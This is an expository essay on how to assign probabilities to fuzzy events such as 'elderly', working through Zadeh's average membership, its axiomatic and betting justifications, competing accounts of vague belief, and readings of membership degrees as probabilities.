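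Baldwin and colleagues made a different objection, that Zadeh's formula allows a conditional probability to exceed the corresponding possibility. They took three equally likely outcomes a, b and c, and a condition that applies to them to degrees 1, 0.4 and 0.35. Given the condition, the possibility of "b or c" is the larger of the two degrees, 0.4. Its probability is (0.4 + 0.35)/1.75, or about 0.43. Replacing the product with another "and" doesn't change this, because "b or c" is an ordinary set and every candidate gives the same result. The objection depends on requiring possibility to be an upper limit on probability. Zadeh had called his own version of that principle "not a precise law", and Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that he had something weaker in mind.

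Provinský avoids the conflict by redefining an event as a set of words. He describes water with three words, "cold", "tepid" and "hot", whose degrees add up to 1 at every temperature. The probability of an event is the average of its words' combined degrees. "Not hot" is the set containing "cold" and "tepid". All of Kolmogorov's axioms hold for these sets, so ordinary conditioning and Bayes's theorem apply, and "hot" given "hot" has probability 1. "Hot" and "not hot" are different sets even at a temperature where both have degree 1/2, so the argument about A and not-A does not apply.

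The drawback is that the basic words exclude one another. "The water is hot and tepid" has probability 0, even at a temperature where each word applies to degree 1/2. This is right for someone who has to choose one label for each sample of water, but less natural for a speaker who thinks that water at that temperature is a bit of both.

### Mean, variance and entropy

Zadeh also defined a mean and a variance for a fuzzy event, using the weights that come from conditioning on it. If x is a number, such as an age, the mean of A is

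m(A) = (sum of x × μ(x) × p(x)) / P(A).

Suppose everyone in the 40–64 band is 50 and everyone in the top band is 75. The mean age of the elderly is then 0.27 × 50 + 0.73 × 75, or about 68. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean using the same weights, is about 123, so the standard deviation is about 11 years.

His entropy of a fuzzy event adapts a measure that Claude Shannon had introduced for communication. Shannon's entropy is the average of −log p over all the outcomes, and it is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. Zadeh multiplied each term by the degree of membership:

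H(A) = −(sum of μ(x) × p(x) × log p(x)).

With logarithms to base 2, "elderly" has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If we replace it with the ordinary set of everyone aged 40 or over, the entropy is about 0.91 bits. Jumarie (1991), in *A (New) Measure of Fuzzy Uncertainty via Interval Analysis*, objected that, on this definition, making a set fuzzy reduces our uncertainty about it. The entropy does fall, because lowering a degree of membership can only make its term smaller. Jumarie thought dividing the entropy by P(A) would make the problem less obvious. That gives 2.54 bits for "elderly" and 2.28 for the ordinary set, which reverses the order in this case.

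The objection assumes that H(A) is meant to measure uncertainty about A. The formula fits better as a measure of A's share of the population's total entropy. The entropies of "elderly" and "not elderly" add up to 1.95 bits, the ordinary Shannon entropy of the four age bands. If H(A) is a share of that total, a lower degree of membership should make it smaller.

### Very likely to be young

Zadeh later used the probability of a fuzzy event as one step in a theory of meaning. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, written in the 1980s, he argued that standard probability theory cannot express a sentence such as "it is very likely that Mary is young". Neither "young" nor "very likely" has a sharp boundary.

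Zadeh had already analyzed such sentences in 1978, with John in place of Mary. He first calculates the probability of the fuzzy event "young" from what someone believes about John's age. He then finds the degree to which that probability counts as "very likely", which has its own membership function over the range from 0 to 1. On his curve, a probability of 0.8 counts as very likely to degree 0.25, and 0.9 to degree 0.77. The sentence therefore places a flexible limit on the beliefs about John's age that would fit it, rather than stating a probability.

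## Is average membership the right rule for a fuzzy event?

Zadeh's probability of 0.185 for "elderly" is an average degree of membership. Averaging gives the usual probabilities when every degree is 0 or 1, but so do other rules. We could count only the people whose degree is at least 0.5, which gives 0.15. Babicová (2020), in *Neurčitosť, štruktúry a kategórie*, reports the mathematician Mirko Navara's observation that the average is a natural extension of ordinary probability, but that Zadeh gave no mathematical reason for choosing it. Mathematicians have since derived the averaging rule from axioms and from an argument about bets.

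### Laws that other rules also obey

One might hope that the familiar laws of probability leave only the average. One of them is the addition law for "or" and "and", which Zadeh's probability obeys when these take the larger and the smaller of two degrees. But suppose we square every degree before averaging. "Elderly" then gets

0.04 × 0.25 + 0.81 × 0.15 = 0.1315,

and the law still holds. The larger and the smaller of two degrees are just the same two degrees in a different order, so their squares have the same total. The same is true of any other rescaling that leaves 0 and 1 where they are.

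Squaring does break the complement rule. The squared degrees of "not elderly" are 1, 1, 0.64 and 0.01, which average 0.7615, so the probabilities of "elderly" and "not elderly" add up to 0.893 instead of 1. We might therefore add the complement rule as a second requirement. Smets's postulate about conditional probabilities is equivalent to this rule when the condition is the whole population.

The two requirements together are still not enough to single out average membership. If we replace each degree a with 3a² − 2a³, degrees below 1/2 fall and those above it rise by matching amounts. For example, 0.2 becomes 0.104 and 0.9 becomes 0.972. "Elderly" then has probability 0.1718 and "not elderly" 0.8282, which add up to 1, and the law for "or" and "and" still holds.

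The search for better axioms goes back at least to *Fuzzy probability measures* (1981), by Erich Peter Klement and colleagues, a year before Smets proposed his. The axiom that singles out average membership uses a different definition of "or".

### Five fifths make a whole

In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, a sentence can have any truth value from 0 to 1. One of its versions of "or" is the bounded sum, which adds two truth values and caps the result at 1. The matching "and" adds the two values and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result would be negative. Under this "and", two fuzzy events therefore exclude each other if their degrees of membership never add up to more than 1.

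A state is a rule that gives the whole population the value 1 and satisfies

s(A or B) = s(A) + s(B)

whenever A and B exclude each other, with "or" as the bounded sum. For ordinary events this is Kolmogorov's addition rule. It also includes the complement rule, because the degrees of "elderly" and "not elderly" add up to exactly 1 for everybody.

Under this axiom, the value of a fuzzy event must be its average membership. Take a fuzzy event that has degree 0.2 for people aged 40 to 64 and 0 for everyone else. Five copies of it add up to the ordinary event "aged 40 to 64", which has probability 0.25, so each copy must have the value 0.05. Similarly, ten copies of an event with degree 0.1 for people aged 65 or over add up to the ordinary event "aged 65 or over", which has probability 0.15, so each copy has the value 0.015. Nine of these copies add up to an event with degree 0.9 and value 0.135.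 "Elderly" is the sum of the 0.2 event and the 0.9 event, so its value is 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185.

The same steps work for every fraction. A degree that is not a fraction lies between fractions as close to it as we like, and a state never gives a larger fuzzy set a lower value, so the value for that degree is determined too. Squaring fails at the first step, since each of the five copies would have the value 0.01, and these would add up to 0.05 instead of 0.25.

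Daniele Mundici introduced states in 1995 to capture a proposition's average degree of truth, according to Flaminio, Godo and Ugolini (2018), in *Towards a Probability Theory for Product Logic*. The general result is the Kroupa–Panti theorem, which also covers sentences that do not describe a population. Panti, in *Invariant Measures in Free MV-algebras*, proves that each state is the average truth value with respect to exactly one ordinary probability. (Strictly, this is a regular Borel probability measure, the standard kind for continuous spaces.)

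For sentences, the average is taken over all the ways of assigning truth values. If the basic sentences are "Ann is elderly" and "Ann is tall", an assignment is a pair of degrees of truth, which is a point in a square. The ordinary probability spreads a total weight of 1 over the square, and the state's value for "Ann is elderly and tall" is the weighted average of that sentence's degree over the square. The theorem therefore reduces the probability of many-valued sentences to an average taken with Kolmogorov's kind of probability.

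It does not determine the weights without further conditions. Panti shows that, with two or more basic sentences, only the uniform distribution both stays the same under every transformation of the sentences that preserves their logical relations and gives probability 0 to thin sets of assignments, such as a line across the square. This distribution is chosen on logical grounds, much as Carnap's measures were. Like the equal weights that Carnap rejected, it makes the basic sentences independent and so prevents learning.

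The derivation of the average assumes that degree 0.2 is a fifth of full membership. If the degrees for "elderly" only rank people from less to more elderly, we have no reason to think that five degrees of 0.2 add up to one full membership. Squaring every degree keeps the ranking but changes the average from 0.185 to 0.1315. The axiom is reasonable for something like the fraction of a glass that is full, but applying it to a vague word requires some account of what the word's degrees measure.

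In product logic, for example, "and" multiplies two degrees. Flaminio and colleagues define its states using the law for the larger and the smaller degree, and they too prove that every state is an average with respect to a unique ordinary probability on assignments. Averaging the squares of the degrees 0.2 and 0.9 satisfies their axioms. This is consistent with their theorem, because the result is also the plain average for a population whose degrees are 0.04 and 0.81. Squaring preserves all the operations of product logic, so nothing in the logic distinguishes the two populations. The complement rule does not distinguish them either, because "not A" has degree 0 whenever A has a degree above 0.

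### Logics with a word for "probably"

A state assigns probabilities to sentences but is not part of their language. Since the 1990s, Petr Hájek and others have instead added "probably" to the language of a fuzzy logic. If the probability of rain is 0.3, the sentence "it will probably rain" is true to degree 0.3. Łukasiewicz's operations then combine such sentences into larger ones.

*Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko, 2026) uses a logic of this kind to explain observed frequencies. In its example, a town's weather records show that at least 20% of days were both cold and rainy. An explanation gives probabilities for sunny days and warm days that imply this figure when combined with what we already know. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) adds knowledge and actions,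 so that one bidder at an auction can estimate the probability that another knows an item is rare.

The events in both logics are crisp, since it either rains or does not and the bidder either knows or does not. Only the statements about probability have intermediate truth values. For example, Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár's logic can express the claim that a probability is not much less than 0.7, which is fully true if the probability is at least 0.7 and true to degree 0.8 if it is 0.5. Neither logic assigns a probability to "elderly" as a fuzzy event. In 2018, Flaminio, Godo and Ugolini built a logic on product logic that does have many-valued events, and in it "the person drawn is probably elderly" could be true to degree 0.185.

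### Bets that pay in proportion to truth

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would trade bets on it. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (Flaminio, 2021) describes a bookmaker who sets a price for each of several events and a gambler who then chooses the stakes. At a price of 0.3, a gambler who stakes 1 pays 0.3 and receives 1 if the event occurs. Stakes can be negative, which reverses the roles, so the bookmaker has to buy and sell at the same price. The prices are coherent if no combination of stakes makes the bookmaker lose in every possible case. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they agree with some probability that satisfies the ordinary addition rule.

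Jeff Paris extended this theorem to several non-classical logics, and *Bookmaking over infinite-valued events* (Mundici, 2007) extended it to Łukasiewicz logic. There, a bet pays in proportion to how true the event is, so a bet of 1 on "elderly" returns 0.2 if the person drawn is 50 and 0.9 if the person is 70. The prices are coherent exactly when they extend to a state.

Suppose someone pays 0.5 for a bet on "elderly" and 0.6 for one on "not elderly", or 1.1 in total. The bets return 0.2 and 0.8 for a 50-year-old, 0.9 and 0.1 for a 70-year-old, and 0 and 1 for a child. The returns always add up to 1, so the buyer always loses 0.1. If the prices instead come from averaging squared memberships, the two bets cost 0.893 together and still return 1, so the bookmaker always loses 0.107.

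The other rescaling gave 0.1718 and 0.8282, which add up to 1, so these two bets alone do not guarantee anyone a loss. But the bookmaker may also offer bets on people's ages. A bet on "elderly" pays the same as 0.2 of a bet on "aged 40 to 64" plus 0.9 of a bet on "aged 65 or over". At prices of 0.25 and 0.15, this bundle costs 0.185. A gambler can buy "elderly" for 0.1718, sell the bundle for 0.185, and gain 0.0132 whoever is drawn.

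The bundle also shows that the betting argument depends on how bets pay. A bet that pays in proportion to a degree is a bet on an ordinary random variable, and its fair price is the average of that variable. Flaminio makes the same connection, noting that Mundici's theorem implies a similar one for bets on bounded continuous random variables. If bets paid the square of the degree instead, the same reasoning would make 0.1315 the only safe price for "elderly". So the betting argument supports the average only for people who already accept that a half-true event should pay half the prize. They would also have to agree on the degrees before settling a bet.

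Coherence allows a bookmaker to sell bets on a possible event for nothing, even though the bookmaker can then lose money but never make any. In the 1950s Abner Shimony and John Kemeny proposed a stricter condition, under which any set of bets that could lose the bookmaker money could also earn some. Carnap had prompted interest in this condition by studying measures that give probability 0 only to contradictions. Flaminio proves the corresponding result for Łukasiewicz logic, that prices meet the stricter condition exactly when they extend to a state that gives 0 only to sentences whose degree is always 0.

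### Belief in borderline cases

The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in 2010 that the same average describes rational belief. On this view, a person's degree of belief in a proposition is its expected truth value. To calculate it, we take each possible situation, multiply its probability by the proposition's degree of truth there, and add the results. Suppose we know that Ann is either 50 or 70 and consider the two equally likely. Our degree of belief that she is elderly should then be

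0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

If a proposition has no borderline cases, every degree of truth is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an ordinary probability. If we know all the relevant facts, only one situation is possible, so our degree of belief equals the proposition's degree of truth. On Smith's thesis, someone who knows only the age structure of our population should believe to degree 0.185 that the person drawn is elderly, so Zadeh's number becomes a degree of belief in a single proposition.

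Smith wants a single degree of belief because people have to act. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, quotes his example of a dog that may be dangerous. We may be unsure both what the dog will do and whether that would count as dangerous, but we cannot "back away slowly and run screaming" at the same time. Keefe replies that people's tendencies to act may be too messy to sum up in one number.

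Keefe's main objection concerns two people, Bob and Cam, who can both see exactly how tall Tek is. Bob is readier than Cam to call Tek tall because he uses the word more generously. Under Smith's formula, they must have the same degree of belief that Tek is tall, because they agree on the facts and the degree of truth is objective. One could repair the formula by using the degree of truth that each person judges correct. This would keep the average and let Bob and Cam differ, but the theory of truth would no longer determine their degrees of belief.

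Stephen Schiffer had earlier proposed that borderline cases produce a separate kind of partial belief. *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* (Wright 2006) discusses Schiffer's example of Tom, a man who gradually loses hair and gains weight. An observer with no scales gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that Tom weighs over 220 pounds, and 0.6 to the claim that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.36. But if the observer is inclined to degree 0.6 to call Tom fat, and to the same degree to call him bald, it seems reasonable to be just as inclined to call him both. Schiffer concluded that this kind of partial belief in two claims together takes the smaller of their degrees instead of the product.

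Smith's formula can give both results. The claims about weight and hair are each true or false, so the formula reduces to ordinary probability and gives 0.36. If "fat" and "bald" both apply to Tom to degree 0.6, "fat and bald" also applies to him to degree 0.6. The example therefore counts against using the laws of probability for every partial belief, but not against expected truth.

Schiffer's other contrast is harder for Smith to account for. We could find out Tom's weight by weighing him, but no further measurement would settle whether he is fat. Wright adds that when soldiers march past in order of decreasing height, it sounds wrong to say that each is less *likely* to be tall than the one before. The figure of 0.55 for Ann combines uncertainty about her age with the vagueness of "elderly", and we can't tell from the number how much comes from each.

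*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) argues that this can matter in practice, because two rational people with the same preferences and the same combined degree of belief may decide differently. In an invented example, one person knows that Ann is elderly to degree 0.5, and another thinks it equally likely that "elderly" applies to her fully or not at all. Both have a degree of belief of 0.5 that she is elderly, but only the second has a reason to pay to see her birth certificate before betting. Smith could answer that they decide differently because they have different beliefs about Ann's age. That seems right for this case, but it means the combined degree of belief is not enough to predict what they will do.

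Hartry Field had already proposed, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, that degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation need not add up to 1. He treats the degree of belief in a proposition as the probability that it is *determinately* true. Someone who is certain that Joe is a borderline case of being rich gives degree 0 to both "Joe is rich" and "Joe is not rich", but degree 1 to "Joe is rich or Joe is not rich", because Field keeps classical logic.

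We can apply this to our population by treating everyone 65 or over as clearly elderly, everyone under 40 as clearly not elderly, and the rest as borderline. The degree of belief is then 0.15 that the person drawn is elderly and 0.60 that they are not. The remaining 0.25 is the probability of drawing a borderline case.

If the bets paid in proportion to truth, a gambler could buy both at these prices for 0.75 and always receive 1. But Field's numbers are fair prices for bets that pay only in clear cases, so neither bet pays if the person drawn is 50. Smith's numbers and Field's are therefore fair prices for different bets, and the rule against sure losses cannot settle which kind of bet measures belief in a borderline case.

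### Probabilities that are not single numbers

In 1979 Ronald Yager proposed that the probability of a fuzzy event should itself be fuzzy. His method uses level cuts, ordinary sets that each contain the elements whose membership meets a given threshold.

| Threshold | Elderly | Not elderly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
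| Above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 |

As the threshold rises, the probability of "elderly" falls from 0.40 to 0.15 and then to 0. Yager kept all three values and assigned each a degree equal to the highest threshold at which it occurs. The probability of "elderly" is then 0.40 to degree 0.2, 0.15 to degree 0.9, and 0 to degree 1.

Giving the probability of each level cut keeps information that the average discards, so it can distinguish two towns with the same average membership of 0.2 in "elderly". In the first town, "elderly" applies to every resident to degree 0.2, so the cuts at levels up to 0.2 contain everyone and the higher cuts contain no one. In the second, it applies fully to a fifth of the residents and not at all to the rest, so every cut above level 0 has probability 0.2.

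But the result is hard to interpret as a probability. The value with the highest degree for "elderly" is 0, because the word does not apply fully to anyone. The complement rule also fails in its natural form. Subtracting the values for "elderly" from 1 gives 0.60 with degree 0.2 and 1 with degree 1, whereas the cuts for "not elderly" give 0.60 with degree 1 and 1 with degree 0.1. The cuts are better seen as describing how membership varies across the population, and one can still calculate the average from them.

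Zadeh later allowed fuzzy probabilities in his 1984 paper "Fuzzy Probabilities", but for a different reason. He pointed out that the data behind probabilities are often incomplete or unreliable, so a probability may be known only as "about 0.25". Suppose the share of people aged 40 to 64 could be anything from 0.20 to 0.30, while the share aged 65 or over is still 0.15. The average for "elderly" then lies between 0.175 and 0.195. The imprecision comes from the data, and the rule for combining shares with degrees is the same as in 1968.

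A more radical option is to give up additivity. *On the Expected Value of Fuzzy Events* studies rules that only have to be monotone, meaning that a larger fuzzy set never gets a lower value. Several of them start from the level cuts. Shilkret's integral multiplies each threshold by the share of people who reach it and takes the largest product, which for "elderly" is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. Sugeno's integral takes the smaller of the threshold and the share at each level, then picks the largest of these, which is 0.2. It is hard to see why either should be the probability of "elderly" when we know the shares. Sugeno's rule also compares a degree of membership directly with a proportion of people, as if both were on the same scale.

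Choquet's integral has a clearer use. It averages the values of the level cuts over all thresholds, which gives 0.185 again if those values are ordinary probabilities. They need not be. Suppose the records show that 15% of people are between 40 and 64 and 5% are 65 or over, while another 20% are known only to be at least 40. The proportion we can be sure of is 0.05 for "65 or over" but 0.40 for "40 or over", more than the sum of what we can be sure of in the two bands. Choquet's integral for "elderly" is then

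0.2 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.115.

This is the ordinary average if everyone of uncertain age is under 65. If they are all 65 or over, the average is 0.255. This function counts only what the evidence guarantees, so it is a belief function. Field's degrees of belief have the same mathematical form. *Coherence in the aggregate* (2016) gives a betting method for belief functions on many-valued events. Additivity fails here because the records are incomplete, and each way of completing them gives Zadeh's average again.

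## Is a degree of membership itself a probability?

So far we have invented the degrees of "elderly", such as 0.9 for a 70-year-old in our population. Anyone who uses fuzzy sets in practice has to explain what such a number measures. Many researchers have proposed that a degree of membership is a probability, and some of them conclude that fuzzy sets add nothing to probability theory.

### What 0.9 might mean

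One proposal is to measure a degree of membership by survey. If 90 of 100 people say a 70-year-old is elderly, the degree is 0.9. *Fuzzy sets and membership functions based on probabilities* (Beliakov, 1996) treats the fuzziness that comes from differences of opinion as simple averaging of this kind. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013, written in 1988) discusses a view it attributes to Hisdal, that a word like "young" has a sharp meaning for each person and becomes fuzzy only in a group.

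The share of people who say a word applies can differ from the degree to which they think it applies. Suppose 100 people all think "elderly" applies to a 70-year-old, but only partly. If they have to answer yes or no, all 100 may say yes. The share is then 1, although each person thinks the degree is less than 1.

Loginov suggested in 1966, a year after Zadeh's first paper on fuzzy sets, that a degree of membership is a conditional probability. Cattaneo's *The Likelihood Interpretation as the Foundation of Fuzzy Set Theory* traces similar ideas back to Max Black in 1937 and Karl Menger in 1951. For a 70-year-old's membership in the set of elderly people, the condition is that the person is 70, but the event is less obvious. Coletti and Scozzafava (2004) developed an answer within de Finetti's theory of coherent belief in *Conditional Probability, fuzzy sets, and possibility*. *Conditional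 non–additive measures and fuzzy sets* (Coletti and Vantaggi, 2013) gives the event as "You claim that this person is elderly", where "You" is a real or imaginary speaker. This is an ordinary event, since You either make the claim or don't.

On a third reading, "elderly" has many possible boundaries. The word picks out a random set, meaning a set of ages that depends on chance, and 0.9 is the probability that this set contains 70. Zadeh credits early links between fuzzy sets and random sets to Orlov, to Wang Peizhuang and Elie Sanchez, and to Goodman and Nguyen, all between 1980 and 1985.

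Other readings don't involve chance. *On the semantics of fuzzy logic* (1991) interprets fuzzy logic through degrees of similarity between possible situations. The paper works with abstract situations, but the idea can be illustrated with ages. If an 80-year-old is clearly elderly and similarity falls by 0.01 for each year of difference, a 70-year-old is elderly to degree 0.9. Dubois and Prade (1996), in *New Trends and Open Problems in Fuzzy Logic and Approximate Reasoning*, also list preference among the main meanings of a fuzzy set. For example, a rent of 900 euros might suit a tenant to degree 0.6.

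Finally, one can take the degree of truth as basic, part of what "elderly" means. This avoids the problems of surveys and random boundaries, but it gives us no way to tell whether the right number is 0.9 or 0.8. It also doesn't justify the assumption, used in the argument for Zadeh's average, that degree 0.2 is a fifth of full membership. Reading the degree as a probability does justify it, because a probability of 0.2 is a fifth of certainty.

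### Why the degrees need not add up to 1

The degrees of "elderly" over our four age bands add up to 1.1, but they could still be conditional probabilities, because each would have a different condition. Suppose a speaker is told a person's age and asked whether the person is elderly.

| Age band | Says yes | Does not say yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 18–39 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40–64 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
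| 65+ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each row is a probability distribution, so it adds up to 1. The "yes" column gives the probability of the same answer at different ages, so it need not add up to any particular total. Statisticians call such a column a likelihood, which Ronald Fisher clearly distinguished from probability in 1921.

To get a distribution over ages, we also need to know how common each age is. Bayes's rule then gives

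P(x given "elderly") = μ(x) × P(x) / P("elderly").

In our population this gives 0.27 for people aged 40 to 64 and 0.73 for those aged 65 or over, the same weights as in Zadeh's conditional probability. Coletti (2013), in *Inference with probabilistic and fuzzy information*, points out that this use of the formula is unusual because the starting probabilities usually come from statistical data, while the likelihood is a subjective judgement about a word.

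When we have no information about how common each age is, Dubois and Prade give every age a possibility of 1. They show that the possibility that Mary is a certain age, given that she is young, then equals the degree to which someone of that age is young. Zadeh used this rule to turn membership functions into possibilities. Dubois and Prade derive it from the same general formula that yields Bayes's rule when we know the probabilities.

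A likelihood also has no fixed scale, so only the ratios between the degrees matter. Cattaneo explains why with two people who each choose a word for John, one choosing "tall" and the other "very tall". Suppose that at John's height the probabilities of these choices are 0.6 and 0.3. The probability that the first person says "tall" and the second "very tall" is 0.18, but the probability that they choose the words in either order is 0.36. Knowing who said which word gives no information about John's height, so a factor of 2 that applies at every height should not matter.

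This creates a problem for Zadeh's average. If only ratios matter, degrees of 0.2 and 0.9 carry the same information as 0.222 and 1, but the average rises from 0.185 to 0.206. Cattaneo therefore finds that the likelihood reading only partly justifies Zadeh's definition. The average is still useful for comparing two towns, because the ratio of their averages does not depend on the scale. Coletti and Vantaggi keep the conditional probabilities, not just their ratios. On their reading, the probability that You call the person drawn elderly must be 0.185 by the ordinary rules of probability.

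### A boundary drawn at random

Dubois and Prade raise a problem with treating 0.9 as the probability that a 70-year-old is elderly. If the outcomes are ages, an event is a set of ages, and 70 either belongs to that set or does not. The probability of the event given an age of 70 must therefore be 1 or 0. It can be 0.9 only if an outcome includes something besides the age.

Nguyen, Wang and Wu (2004), in *On Probabilistic Methods in Fuzzy Theory*, describe a construction in which a degree of membership is a probability. We draw a person from the population and, separately, a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1. We call the person elderly if their degree of membership is at least t. A 70-year-old with degree 0.9 is therefore called elderly with probability 0.9, and a 50-year-old with degree 0.2 with probability 0.2.

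An outcome is now a pair (x, t), and the event is

E = all pairs (x, t) with t ≤ μ(x).

This set is crisp because every pair either meets the condition or does not. For each person x, the condition is met with probability μ(x), so P(E) is the average degree of membership, 0.185.

We can picture all the outcomes as a square with sides of length 1. Each age band takes up its share of the width, and the height is the threshold. E is the region under the membership function, and Zadeh's average finds its area by adding up vertical columns. Adding up horizontal strips instead, one for each range of thresholds, gives the same sum as Baldwin's random thresholds:

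0.2 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.185.

The strips correspond to the level cuts in Yager's method.

The same steps work for any fuzzy event, so its probability is the ordinary probability of a crisp event in a larger space. For single events, Zadeh's definition therefore requires only Kolmogorov's probability theory.

But the construction does not show that vagueness is a kind of randomness. The threshold might represent the different standards of different speakers, or one speaker's uncertainty about the right standard. It might also be only a device for calculating. We can estimate the area of a lake by dropping points at random on a map and counting how many land in the water, even though the lake's area is not a matter of chance.

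The degrees also don't determine how the boundary varies. In the construction above, one threshold applies to all ages, but drawing a separate threshold for each age band would give the same degrees.

| Set called "elderly" | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or over | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 65 or over | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 40–64 only | 0 | 0.02 |
| Nobody | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Both versions give degrees of 0.2 and 0.9 and an average of 0.185. But a speaker would call both a 50-year-old and a 70-year-old elderly 20% of the time in the first version and 18% of the time in the second. Nguyen and colleagues call fuzziness "a weakened form of randomness" because a membership function does not, in general, determine the random set it comes from.

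With one threshold, the possible sets are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. Nguyen and colleagues note that no other nested random set gives the same degrees of membership. Nesting is natural for "elderly", since hardly anyone would apply the word to a 50-year-old but not to a 70-year-old. It is less natural for "beautiful", because people disagree about which of two paintings is more beautiful.

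### Elderly and tall

How the boundaries vary matters when we combine descriptions. Suppose a 70-year-old is elderly to degree 0.9 and tall to degree 0.6, and we read both degrees as probabilities that a speaker will say yes. The probability that the speaker says yes to both can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. It is 0.6 if everyone who would call this person tall would also call them elderly, and 0.54 if the two answers are independent. Fuzzy logic instead fixes the degree of "elderly and tall" by a rule, such as taking the smaller degree.

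Cattaneo derives two such rules from the likelihood reading. If the two reports provide independent information, their degrees multiply. Without that assumption, he takes the highest value compatible with the degrees, which is the smaller of the two. His rule for "not" is much less like Zadeh's. The absence of a report that John is tall gets degree 1 at every height, because only the ratios of the likelihood are fixed. Speakers might hardly ever report anyone's height, and then the absence of a report would tell us almost nothing about John.

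The random threshold gives a different result from Zadeh's rule for "elderly and not elderly". If "not elderly" means that the person's degree is below the threshold, nobody can be both, so the probability is 0, whereas Zadeh's rule gave 0.065. We can recover his value by comparing the degree of "not elderly" with the threshold instead. A 50-year-old then counts as both elderly and not elderly at a threshold of 0.1, since 0.2 and 0.8 both reach it, and a 70-year-old counts as neither at 0.95.

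Both versions of "not elderly" have probability 0.815, so we cannot tell from the number which one a speaker means. Coletti and Vantaggi make a similar distinction between claiming that someone is not elderly and not claiming that they are elderly. On their account, a speaker may claim that a person is elderly, that the person is not elderly, both, or neither. This fits how people talk about borderline cases ("well, she is and she isn't"), but it only describes what people are willing to claim, which may be false.

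### Is probability enough?

The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman thought this made fuzzy sets unnecessary. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that for reasoning under uncertainty "probability is all that is needed". Cheeseman attributed the rival theories to the mistaken idea that every probability is a frequency. A vague boundary has no obvious frequency, but a person can still have a degree of belief about what a vague word means. *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (Cheeseman, 1985) added that fuzzy methods represent information exactly as probabilistic ones do, and that where the calculations differ, the probabilistic approach assumes less.

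The statistician Dennis Lindley also argued, in 1987, that probability is the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty. The argument is strong when a vague word is a clue to something definite. If a witness says that a thief was elderly, a detective can estimate how likely the witness would be to call each suspect elderly, given the suspect's age, and then apply Bayes's rule. The detective can do this without deciding whether a 50-year-old can be partly elderly.

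Cheeseman's own account of membership is less successful. He described a class by a typical member and the expected departures from it. An object's degree of membership is how likely its features would be if it belonged to the class. For "elderly", this is the probability of a person's age given that the person is elderly, the reverse of the conditional probability in Loginov's reading. It depends on how common each age is. Few people live to 105, so a 105-year-old would be elderly only to a tiny degree.

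Cheeseman also relied on a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox, which derives the laws of probability from general requirements on any numerical measure of plausibility. One requirement is that the plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its negation. Dubois and Prade reply that this rules out in advance any theory that uses two numbers, one for how certain a statement is and one for how possible it is. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and someone who has seen it tossed a million times, with heads half the time, may both give heads a probability of 1/2. With two numbers, the first person can give heads a certainty of 0 and a possibility of 1, while the second gives 1/2 for both.

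That reply concerns the best measure of belief. Cox's theorem has less bearing on the degree to which a 70-year-old is elderly, because someone who knows the person's age can still use a degree between 0 and 1. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) defends probability with de Finetti's betting argument. But it separates uncertainty about whether a proposition is true from vagueness in the proposition itself, and accepts that some version of fuzzy logic may suit vagueness.

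Singpurwalla and Booker (2004), in *Membership functions and probability measures of fuzzy sets*, tried to bring fuzzy sets inside probability theory. They used subjective probability, a method for learning from expert testimony, and Laplace's imaginary genie, who knows everything, including whether each person belongs to the class of elderly people. The rest of us are uncertain how the genie classifies each person, and we treat an expert's membership function as evidence about that.

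Suppose we start with a probability of 0.3 that the genie classifies a 50-year-old as elderly, and an expert gives a degree of 0.2. If we use 0.2 as the likelihood of "elderly" and 0.8 as the likelihood of "not elderly", Bayes's rule gives

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.10.

If we start from 1/2 instead, the answer is 0.2, the expert's degree. Doing the same for every age and averaging over the population gives Zadeh's 0.185. So his average is a special case, for someone with no initial leaning either way. The mathematics is ordinary Bayesian updating. The assumption that the genie has a sharp classification to know is harder to accept, since many people think "elderly" is vague precisely because no such classification exists.

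Zadeh's answer to such proposals was that probability theory and fuzzy logic complement each other. In *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, Zadeh (2002) went further and argued that probability theory should itself be based on fuzzy logic. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026), in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, still defend the complementary view, arguing that probability needs well-defined propositions before it can measure our uncertainty about them. The random threshold weakens this argument for single words because it turns a fuzzy event into a well-defined one, but it does not supply Zadeh's rules for combining words.

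### Half true and half believed

In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001), Dubois and Prade argued that much of the dispute came from confusing degrees of belief with degrees of truth. Carnap had made the same distinction for sharp hypotheses when he denied that a degree of confirmation is a truth value between true and false. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) add in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, a 1995 paper, that if we reserve "uncertainty" for degrees of belief, fuzzy logic does not deal with uncertainty.

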